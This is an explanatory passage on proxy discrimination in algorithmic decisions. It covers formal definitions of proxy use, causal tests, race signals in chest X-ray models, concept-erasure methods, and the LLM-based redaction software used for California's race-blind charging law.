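5. Ask a person to judge whether each proxy use is acceptable. A lender might defend joblessness as a business necessity, for example, even if it correlates with gender.
6. Repair the unacceptable ones by replacing a nearby part of the calculation with a constant, choosing whichever replacement costs the least accuracy.

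The formula requires *u* and S to predict each other. With enough inputs, all of them together will predict S, so almost every model would fail a test that checked only whether *u* predicts S. Also requiring S to predict *u* narrows the search to the part of the calculation that corresponds to the protected attribute.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a standard census data set, treating a prediction of high income as a loan approval. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The tree's first question used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that question but replaced a later one about education with a constant, which sharply reduced the influence of relationship status on the decision.

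They also examined the promotion rule at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. This fits the idea that a final result can hide an association in the steps before it, but with only 118 candidates, such small differences are weak evidence.

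### Proxies in a linear model

A scoring formula that adds up weighted inputs is easier to search for proxies. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) lets a component include any fraction, from none to all, of each weighted input. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute S, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole prediction. An optimisation program can search the infinitely many components in under a second.

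They applied this to a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. S was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73, but a component combining 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Checking the inputs one at a time would therefore have missed the strongest proxy. The model's predictions had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates.

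The results were milder for Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues did not have the real model, so they fitted a linear one that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. They found only weak proxies for race, and much of what they found came from an input recording gang membership. Their method lets an auditor exempt an input as justified, and when they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. This result is reassuring only if the police record gang membership accurately and without regard to race, which the method assumes but does not check.

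The method also can't distinguish between the two prices in the opening example. The correlation between P and S there is 0.6, so the component 50P in the blind price has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. The component 20P in the averaged price has the same scores, because the method measures influence relative to the model's own variance. Both prices therefore count as proxy use, and both pass if the auditor exempts the area. The method detects that a price depends on something tied to race, but not whether the charge is the right size.

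### Many ways to split a network

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions that each seem reasonable:

- A model that is influenced by S has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of S has no proxy use.

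A definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs fails because other steps in the program can cancel out a proxy's effect. One alternative defines proxy use by how the program is written, so two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs can receive different verdicts.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, prove a related result about the simplest test, which changes S alone and checks whether the decision changes. In their version of a German credit data set, every applicant who is single and borrowing to buy a car is male. A rule that approves single car buyers and a rule that approves single male car buyers therefore make the same decision about every applicant in the data, but only the rule that mentions sex fails the test.

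This problem is worse in neural networks. A decision tree has a natural list of parts, but in a network any weighted sum of a layer's activations could count as an intermediate computation. An engineer can also multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights, which keeps the network's output the same for every input but changes what each activation represents. Datta and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, along with proxies made of many weak terms scattered through a program.

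An auditor could search every direction in a layer, much as Yeom and colleagues search every component of a linear model, but this might flag too many directions. In the crime model, one component had an association with race of 0.40 and a variance 14.5 times that of the whole prediction, because other inputs cancelled most of its effect. It still counts as a strong proxy. A layer with a thousand units allows far more such cancellations, so a rule against any influential direction associated with race might prohibit nearly every network.

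To be workable for networks, the definition would have to restrict the search for directions. The auditor could fix the layer, the population and the method of finding the direction before looking at the results, then check whether editing activations along that direction changes decisions. A positive result would be informative, but a negative one would apply only to the directions the auditor tried.

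### Setting the proxy by intervention

A causal definition avoids the choice of how to split the program, but needs a theory of where the data came from. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is something that S influences and that, in the analyst's judgement, should not affect the prediction. A model with output *Ŷ* has no proxy discrimination based on P if, for any two values *p* and *p′*,

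Pr(*Ŷ* | do(P = *p*)) = Pr(*Ŷ* | do(P = *p′*)).

The change can also alter the other inputs, which a paired-input test holds fixed. If living in a district affects people's savings, then setting the district changes savings as well, and the definition counts both effects.

Suppose savings are X = αS + βP + noise, where P is the postcode, and the lender's score is *aP* + *bX*. When the analyst sets P to *p*, the score becomes (*a* + *bβ*)*p* + *b*(αS + noise). It stops depending on *p* only if *a* = −*bβ*, which turns the score into *b*(X − βP). The lender therefore has to include the postcode in the model to subtract its effect on savings. If the lender deleted the postcode, that effect would remain in the score.

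The αS term also remains, so race can still affect the score through savings. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, under which every influence of S is acceptable unless it passes through a listed proxy. A lender that forgot to list a proxy would pass the test while still using it. Nobody could write a complete list of proxies for a network that combines a thousand weak cues.

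The sceptical viewpoint instead treats every path from S to the prediction as suspect unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which is one that S influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The classic example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. If department choice is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination by the admissions staff. Someone who thinks the university steered women towards certain departments might not accept department choice as a resolving variable.

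Data alone cannot settle whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues show this by recasting two scenarios from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as causal graphs. The two graphs can produce identical statistics for the protected attribute, the features, the outcome and the best predictor. Yet the predictor discriminates in only one of them, even when both have the same resolving variable.

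Classifying the area as a proxy or as a resolving variable does not single out the averaged price in the opening example. If the area is a proxy, both 160/110 and 145/125 fail, and the insurer has to charge everyone 135. If it is a resolving variable, both pass, because S reaches the price only through the area. Lindholm and colleagues also use an intervention, but on the cost rather than the price. Their averaged price is the expected cost if someone placed a randomly chosen person in the area, assuming that no hidden factor affects both where people live and what they cost. This price suits a rule that lets the insurer charge only for the area's own effect.

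The causal and program-based tests can also give opposite results. The repaired score *b*(X − βP) has no proxy discrimination under the causal definition. But its component −*bβP* may be closely associated with race and have a large variance, so Yeom and colleagues' search could flag it. An auditor would then have to excuse the component because it cancels another effect.

The causal repair is also hard to carry out because the analyst needs the true causal effect β, which can differ greatly from the observed gap. In the insurance example, the observed cost gap between the areas is 50, but the causal effect is 20. Lindholm and colleagues decline to build a full causal graph, partly because motor insurers typically use more than fifty inputs.

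Removing the unacceptable influences of S while keeping the resolved ones is even more awkward. Kilbertus and colleagues find that the model must generally take S itself as an input, both in training and in use. A lender would then have to enter each applicant's race when deciding on a loan, and would probably have to defend this against a claim of direct discrimination.

### Can race vary on its own?

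Causal graphs usually show race or sex as a single point with arrows leading to its effects. In 2020, Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that this is a mistake.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link in a graph while the others stay as they are. A modular graph of sex implies that sex is a trait that exists apart from the social facts it supposedly causes and would keep its meaning if those facts changed. They hold that many of these "effects" are part of what makes sex a social category, and also what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

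For Berkeley, this means that if being steered towards certain subjects is part of being a woman in that society, an analyst cannot hold department choice fixed and vary only sex. The insurer has a similar problem. If living in a segregated and neglected area is part of belonging to the group, the 20 is not simply the area's own effect, and averaging S out removes only part of the charge for race.

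One reply is to intervene on something other than race. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that interventions on race and gender are hard even to conceive, and recommend intervening on proxies such as names, visual features or the language spoken at home. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger similarly points out that most experiments on discrimination manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. This is a good reply for software, because anyone can change the name in a file and run the program again, whatever the right theory of race may be.

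Lindholm and colleagues' method is another option for insurers, because its formula does not depend on the causal interpretation. It needs only a list of protected attributes, which the legislator supplies, and recorded values for those attributes. Lindholm and colleagues add that the method does not take account of historical injustice and would protect men in the same way if men had the higher costs.

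These replies show that the tests can be run, but they don't remove the objection. An auditor who changes only the name leaves other cues for race in place, while one who changes every cue may also change facts that the lender is entitled to consider. Someone has to decide before the test begins which signals belong to race, which is largely the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise. Kilbertus and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst, who determines whether a variable is a proxy or a resolving variable.

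### Measuring and reducing proxy capacity

Lenders have to screen many features, usually without a causal graph. In November 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposed a simpler test. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test measures a feature's proxy capacity, or how well it reveals S, by its most revealing value or range of values. It flags the feature if membership of the group in some range reaches a threshold *t*. A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. For a group that makes up half the population, a range where 95% of people are members multiplies the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3%, it has to multiply them by about 614. Sharma therefore fixes the multiplier *B* and calculates the threshold from the group's overall share π:

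*t* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

Measures averaged over everyone can miss a proxy that this test detects. In one simulation, a feature did little to predict group membership except in a narrow range, where 91% of people belonged to the group. Its overall AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and its correlation with membership was 0.02.

Whether a feature passes depends on the maximum level allowed for *B*. In the insurance example, 80% of people in area 1 belong to a group that makes up half of all customers, so its *B* is 4. The area fails at a level of 3 (a 75% threshold) but passes at Sharma's illustrative level of 19 (a 95% threshold), even though 30 of the 50 in the blind price gap comes from S. Sharma leaves the level to the lender, which could use already accepted features such as credit scores as a reference point.

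The second part of the method adjusts flagged features so that lenders don't have to delete them. A separate model calculates a correction from the applicant's other features, and the lender adds it to the flagged feature. Training rewards corrections that reduce proxy capacity and penalises large ones. The method uses S only during training.

Sharma tested this on Californian census data, in which little education was a weak proxy for the category "some other race". Before the adjustment, 29% of people in the most revealing range belonged to that category, compared with about 12% overall. One setting of the adjustment reduced that share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education added to a prediction of income. Adding random noise worked much worse. One noise level left the share at 26% and kept only about a tenth of the added accuracy.

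The adjusted feature reveals less about race on its own, but all the features together reveal just as much as before. The correction is a fixed function of the other features, which the lender's model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value exactly. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only single features and that several features can reveal S jointly. Such a screen could miss the 58-input proxy in the crime model, for example.

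Sharma also warns that the test fails when lenders estimate race from data that overlap with the feature being tested. Lenders therefore cannot properly test postcode using an estimate of race based partly on location.

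## X-rays that reveal race: can an attribute be erased from a model?

A lender can check what each input feature reveals about race, but a hospital can't do this with software that reads chest X-rays, because the inputs are pixels and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Hospitals also had little reason to try, since radiologists widely assumed that an X-ray does not show a patient's race.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that software can read race from medical images anyway. They trained ordinary image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large collections of chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They tested each network on new patients and on X-rays from the other hospitals. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 across chest, hand and neck X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest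 CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

The obvious explanations did not account for the models' ability to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body-mass index reached only 0.65. A network still scored 0.96 for Black patients after the researchers removed information about bone density, so the signal did not come from there. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, so the signal was not confined to one part. They even did well on images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible. Nobody therefore knows what to remove from an X-ray to hide race, the way an editor can cross out the racial terms in a police report.

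Researchers still disagree about the source of the signal. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing in words how two sets of radiology images differ, compares X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributes most of the race prediction to non-biological confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction from heart ultrasound was less accurate, generalized poorly to other institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues had tested one version of this objection and found that race prediction held up when they trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment. But staff at one hospital can still X-ray patients differently, and Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, list the position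 from which staff take the X-ray among the major contributors to the signal.

### From reading race to using it

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, whereas diagnostic software is trained to detect disease. For *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, the team took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and replaced its last layer with one that predicted race. This probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The team worried that if such a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell.

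In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced radiologists to name the race of patients in 480 chest X-rays, and the radiologists did barely better than guessing. A probe on CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports, reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients. CheXzero also had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses than the radiologists did.

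How much race information a diagnostic network picks up depends on how developers train it. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images, kept one per patient and randomly rotated and flipped them during training. Their probe for race reached an AUC of 0.64. That is far below the 0.86, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the test sets and racial groups differ.

The most extensive evidence that diagnoses depend on this information comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from each model's activations, and how much the rate of missed diagnoses differed between groups. The two rose together, with a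 correlation of 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs and 0.82 for age in models that detect any abnormality.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. This is plausible, but a correlation across models can't establish it, because a training setting that makes a model encode more about race might widen the gaps in some other way.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) narrow down what the gaps consist of. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and 9 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of activations). They measured how well each model ranked sick patients above healthy ones within each racial group, and how often it wrongly flagged healthy patients when everyone had the same score threshold.

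Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant race difference in ranking, but many had one in false alarms. At the Boston hospital, 107 of the 117 models did, and the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, 54 models did, and the median gap was 6.

A simple racial shortcut would produce this pattern. If a model adds the same amount to the score of every patient in one group, the order of patients within the group stays the same, but more healthy patients in that group cross the threshold. A model that reacted to some other condition more common in that group could also produce the pattern, and Lotfinia and colleagues do not claim to identify the cause. They found the same pattern in models built on an encoder with random weights, so the gap can appear even when the encoder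 has not learned about race. Their results also do not prove that ranking is equal, because in Boston a race difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. That could narrow the gap without the work of retraining. But if a hospital then sets a separate threshold for each race, two patients with the same score can get different results because of their race, which a strict ban on influence would forbid.

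### Corrections in new hospitals

Developers can also try to correct a model during training. One method, DANN, trains a second network to predict the attribute from the first network's activations and penalises the first network when the predictions are correct. Another, GroupDRO, reweights the training examples by group. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the corrected models on new patients from the Boston hospital, both methods could close the gap between age groups in how often the model missed an enlarged heart, with little loss of accuracy.

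The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Models that were accurate in Boston tended to be accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not reliably transfer. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more. One model trained at Stanford had practically no gap between men and women there, but in Boston its rate of wrongly clearing sick patients was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

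A developer usually has data from only one hospital and has to pick a model for use in others. On average, choosing the model whose activations revealed the least about the protected attribute led to smaller gaps in new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN did best. So removing information about S may be useful even to someone who objects only to a model's use of S. The evidence for race is thin because only two of the six X-ray collections record it.

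Sutariya and Petersen tried a simpler method, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On the Boston images, this did not change how well their probe could predict race. On the Stanford images, which they had not used for training, the probe's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the diagnostic AUC hardly changed. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the probe's AUC further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70.

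### What no information about race would require

None of these methods removes all trace of race, and a legislator might ask for a rule that a model's internal representation of a patient contain no information about S. We can work out the drawbacks of such a rule with elementary probability.

Let Z be the representation, meaning the activations from which the model makes its prediction. Suppose Z is independent of S, so that its distribution is the same in every group. Suppose also that Z determines T, so that T = *g*(Z) for some function *g*. Then, for every value *t* and every group *s*,

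Pr(T = *t* | S = *s*) = Pr(*g*(Z) = *t* | S = *s*) = Pr(*g*(Z) = *t*) = Pr(T = *t*).

The middle step holds because anything computed from Z alone is also independent of S. T must therefore be independent of S. So if a disease is more common in one group than in another, a representation that carries no information about the group cannot predict the disease perfectly.

The size of the loss depends on the correlation. Suppose half of all patients belong to a protected group, and 80% of that group and 20% of everyone else have the disease, so T matches S for 80% of people. A prediction made from Z must be positive for the same share *q* of both groups. It is then wrong for at least |0.8 − *q*| of the protected group and at least |*q* − 0.2| of the others. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 0.3 and the accuracy can't exceed 70%. If the model is right about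 every member of the protected group, it must also predict disease for 80% of the others, and it will be wrong about at least 60% of them.

The prevalence of most diseases differs much less between groups. If a disease affects 12% of one group and 8% of another of the same size, the minimum error is half the four-point difference, or 2% of patients. Since 10% of patients have the disease, there would be one error for every five cases.

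The proof therefore shows that no model can satisfy a ban that requires both a representation with no information about S and perfect prediction of a T that correlates with S. Lawmakers could still require the representation to contain no information about S and accept errors in predicting T. This would be hard to defend in medicine, because some of those errors would be missed illnesses or false diagnoses.

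A ban on improper use still makes sense. Consider a radiologist who diagnoses a collapsed lung by seeing it on the X-ray. If the condition is more common in one racial group, someone who read only her reports could guess patients' races slightly better than chance, even though she did not use race to reach any diagnosis. The averaged insurance price was similar in that members of the protected group paid more on average, but nobody paid extra for belonging to it.

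An intermediate rule would allow Z to reveal about S only what T already reveals. Formally, Z must be independent of S among people with the same T. This rule is compatible with perfect prediction, since a Z that consisted only of T would satisfy it. It can also be tested, because any prediction made from such a Z has the same error rates in every group. The unequal false alarms that Lotfinia and colleagues measured are therefore evidence that the models' scores carry some information about race beyond the recorded diagnosis.

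Any fault in T is also a fault in that intermediate rule. If doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, the recorded diagnoses contain those errors, and a model could satisfy the rule while repeating them. A model that represents race without using it could also fail the rule.

### Linear erasure

Concept erasure tries to remove an attribute from a finished model's representation. The standard linear method is LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", by Nora Belrose and colleagues. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, set out how it works. For activations *h* with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it computes

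*r*(*h*) = *h* − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (*h* − μ).

Read from the right, the formula first centres the activations and rescales them so that every direction has the same spread. P then keeps only the part of the centred, rescaled *h* that lies along the direction in which the two groups' means differ. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling of that part and subtracts it from *h*. Afterwards both groups have the same mean. Of all linear transformations that achieve this (allowing for a constant shift), LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

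Equal means are necessary and sufficient to prevent the usual linear classifiers from predicting S. If a developer fits a logistic regression to predict S from the erased activations, it can do no better than give everyone the same score. This guarantee is exact on the data used to fit the eraser but only approximate for new patients.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute, because groups with the same mean can differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure one number is 0 for every White patient, −1 for half of the Black patients and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing from the number, but its square is 0 for every White patient and 1 for every Black patient. Later layers of a neural network can compute similar nonlinear functions, so linear erasure at one layer does not stop them from recovering the attribute.

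He and colleagues also prove a linear version of the conflict between erasure and accuracy. Suppose average activations do not depend on S among people with the same T, which is the linear version of the intermediate rule. Let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average activations of people with and without the disease, and β the difference in disease rates between the groups. The group averages then differ by β(*m*₁ − *m*₀), which LEACE must reduce to zero. If β is not zero, this requires *m*₁ to equal *m*₀. So when disease rates differ, no linear eraser can equalise the groups' average activations both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the disease.

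Chest X-rays of patients who may have a collapsed lung illustrate the problem. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube. In one scenario, a hospital shares representations of its X-rays so that others can detect the condition, but wants to hide who has had the tube. After LEACE, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the erased representations did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Equalising the means separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and the tube was about as hard to detect as before.

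Erasure can also help test whether a model uses an attribute. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-ray models, then trained new diagnostic classifiers on what was left. The rate at which classifiers labelled sick patients healthy then differed less between age groups. This suggests that the original classifiers had relied on something tied to these attributes. Because they erased all three together, we can't tell from this result which one was responsible.

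Removing a direction from a representation can reduce accuracy even if the direction is unrelated to the attribute. To account for this, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) first removes the directions for sex and age, retrains the diagnostic classifier and records the loss of accuracy. It then shuffles the sex and age labels among patients 100 times and repeats the procedure with the meaningless directions each shuffle produces. If the real loss is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the erased directions carried information useful for diagnosis. This comparison alone doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a real effect of age on the body, such as a change in the heart's shape.

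### The information lost in perfect erasure

To defeat every possible classifier, Z must be fully independent of S. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much of the original representation X can survive this. It measures what survives by the mutual information I(Z; X), the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Since the eraser computes Z from X alone,

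I(Z; X) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed H(X | S), the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. Under the paper's assumption that X reveals S completely, H(X | S) equals H(X) − H(S). Perfect erasure therefore loses at least H(S) bits of information, which is one bit for two groups of equal size.

One bit is a tiny part of what an X-ray contains, but a yes-or-no diagnosis also contains at most one bit. In the example where T matches S for 80% of people, the two share 0.28 bits, so a representation independent of S can hold at most 0.72 bits about the disease, no matter how much else it preserves about the lungs.

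No eraser can beat the limit, and for some data no eraser can reach it. The paper also covers partial erasure, where an eraser that keeps *u* bits of the original must leak at least *u* − H(X | S) bits about S, if that number is positive. A developer who wants to keep almost everything in the representation therefore has to leave some of S in it.

### What nonlinear erasure costs in practice

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, built an eraser that aims for full independence and measured what it destroys in the process. Their method relies on a statistic called HSIC, which roughly measures how strongly smooth functions of Z correlate with smooth functions of S. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and S are independent.

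Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between the representation and S while keeping the representation related to the original data and, if the developer supplies labels for T, to T. It then selects combinations of the new activations that keep as much of the wanted information as possible without becoming more aligned with S. These combinations are the input for the next round.

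In tests on language models, the best earlier methods still let a classifier predict race or gender with an accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reduced it to close to chance. One run started with representations from the language model BERT, from which a classifier could predict a person's gender with 99% accuracy. Reducing that accuracy to chance took eight minutes, more than five of which were spent getting it down from 60%.

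A failed probe does not prove that the attribute is gone, so an auditor who certifies a model on the strength of one could easily be wrong. In one of Akbari and colleagues' trials, small neural networks could predict S no better than chance after erasure, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. The neural networks succeeded too once the researchers had reduced the number of dimensions. The information was still there, in a form that was hard to learn from. For their main results, the researchers therefore tried ten classifiers and reported whichever did best.

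To measure how the loss of accuracy depends on the correlation between T and S, they used tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect (African-American English or Standard American English), with dialect standing for race. They varied how strongly the two labels were correlated. In the 80% version, 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad ones were in Standard American English. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions as Obliviator removed more information about race.

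| How often sentiment matches race | Before erasure | Race readable at 75% | Race readable at 65% | Race readable at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When sentiment and race were unrelated, removing nearly all the race information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 80%, accuracy fell by 14.5 points, but the classifier treated the two dialects much more alike. The difference between dialects in how often it predicted a given sentiment fell from 38 percentage points to 7.

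The independence proof explains why erasing race should reduce accuracy more toward the bottom of the table, but not why the reduction is so large. At 80%, the proof allows an accuracy of up to 70%, but only if the representation revealed sentiment perfectly before erasure, which this one did not. Another reason, according to Akbari and colleagues, is that a skewed sample distorts the eraser's estimate of how closely the representation and race are related. A developer who fits an eraser to unrepresentative data may therefore remove more information than necessary.

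The loss of accuracy from erasure also depends on how the model arranges its information. In a well-disentangled representation, different attributes lie in largely separate parts, so an eraser can remove one without damaging the others. Akbari and colleagues tested this on short biographies, where T was the person's profession and S was gender. Erasure reduced accuracy by about the same amount with GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models. The reduction was smaller with a small Llama model and a DeepSeek model, which are more capable and, according to the researchers, better disentangled. When the eraser had profession labels, complete erasure with DeepSeek reduced accuracy only mildly.

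They infer that the losses measured on a model reflect links that model has learned, which may not exist in the world. This is right for the part of the loss that comes from entanglement. Better representations can't remove the rest, because the independence proof still sets a minimum loss wherever profession really correlates with gender. But a company that tests erasure on one badly entangled model and reports a large drop in accuracy has not shown that the rule itself must reduce accuracy that much.

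## Police reports with race removed: what redaction leaves behind

Since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to use police reports with certain racial information removed when deciding whether to file charges. The requirement builds on the Racial Justice Act of 2020, which prohibits the state from seeking a conviction on the basis of race, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025). The newer law supports this ban on race's influence by limiting what prosecutors see.

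Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022), the prosecutor who makes the first charging decision must not know the removed facts, and records only whether to charge. The office then does a second review, using the full report and all other evidence, and chooses the actual charges. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why. Offices may exempt ten classes of case, including homicides, hate crimes and domestic violence, and may add others.

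The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require prosecutors' offices to remove three "direct means" of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses: their stated race or ethnicity, their names, and their skin colour or complexion. Removing indirect clues is optional. In the guidelines' example, the police detain a Black man with a dark complexion and long black hair. The redacted version hides his name, race and complexion but keeps the description of his hair. An office can also leave in the street and neighbourhood.

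Lawmakers had considered a broader rule. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2778* (2022), an analysis for a hearing on 14 June, covers a version that required offices to remove "all means" of identifying race. It also describes a San Francisco pilot whose software hid locations and eye colour. A week after the hearing, the California Legislature changed the wording to "direct means", but the enacted law's findings still describe offices that strip reports of "all data from which the race of the suspect may be determined".

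### From police report to redacted narrative

Half of California's 58 county prosecutors' offices said in early 2025 that they used bc2, free software built by researchers now at New York University and Harvard. Three of them describe and test it in a paper published in September 2026, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026). It processes a report in four steps:

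1. Microsoft software converts every page, including scans, into plain text.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, picks out the narrative, meaning the passages of continuous prose. This leaves behind the form fields, which often include a box for race.
3. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 replaces racial information in the narrative with labels in square brackets.
4. The program compares the result with the original. If the text outside the brackets has changed too much, it rejects the result and tries again.

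The labels let a prosecutor follow who did what. Jane Doe might become "[Victim 3]" wherever she appears, even across several documents, because the program keeps a list of the people whose names it has already replaced. The model has to use each word's context. It should remove "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a person's race but not when it describes a car.

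bc2 removes more than the law requires. It also targets hair colour, hairstyles, eye colour and precise locations, such as addresses, neighbourhoods and shops. It leaves the county and state visible, since a prosecutor already knows where she works.

### Counting what the software misses

To test bc2, Walia and colleagues filed 819 public records requests and collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. Many agencies had blacked out names before releasing their reports, which would have made redaction look easier than it is. The researchers therefore measured missed redactions on 1,067 reports that had no names blacked out and had narratives of at least 250 words. Even a narrative thousands of words long failed if bc2 missed a single item.

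By this measure, 3.3% of narratives contained a name, a mention of race or a physical description after redaction, compared with 98.2% before. Counting locations as well raised the failure rate to 6.7%. The table gives the share of narratives with at least one item of each kind.

| Item | Before redaction | First version of bc2 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
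| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Location | 97.8% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Any of these | 99.7% | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Much of the improvement came from fixing errors the researchers found while testing. The first version sometimes missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male, and left in foreign phrases that could suggest someone's ethnicity. The revised instructions cover both. But the researchers measured the software on the same reports they had used to correct it, and they acknowledge that it may do worse on new ones.

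A stronger language model, GPT-5.5, checked all 1,067 narratives for missed items; no person read them all. It searched each narrative separately for names, race, physical descriptions and locations, and had to quote whatever it flagged. It was sometimes too strict, flagging details such as a person's height. Its instructions also counted hair and eye colour as misses, although the law lets offices leave them in, so some of the 3.3% may not be breaches of the law.

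A critic can also miss the same things as the software it is checking. Walia and colleagues therefore had a human reviewer label a random sample of reports and used a method called design-based supervised learning to correct the critic's results. Let *c* be the critic's verdict on a report (1 if something remains, 0 if not), *h* the human's verdict, and π the probability that the report was in the human sample. In its basic form, the method keeps *c* for every report the human did not check, and for the others uses

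*c* + (*h* − *c*)/π.

Averaging these values over all reports gives the corrected failure rate. If the human and the critic always agree, the correction changes nothing. When they disagree, dividing by π weights each disagreement to account for similar errors that probably exist among the unchecked reports.

The human sample was small for this purpose. Of its 103 reports, 78 had fewer than 250 words, and the main test excluded reports that short. That left 25 reports from a pool of 2,798. Each stands for about 140 reports, so with the basic formula a single disagreement would move the estimate for the pool by five percentage points, which is more than the 3.3%. Walia and colleagues give no margin of error for that figure. The result is good evidence that bc2 removes most of what it should, but not that the true failure rate is close to 3%.

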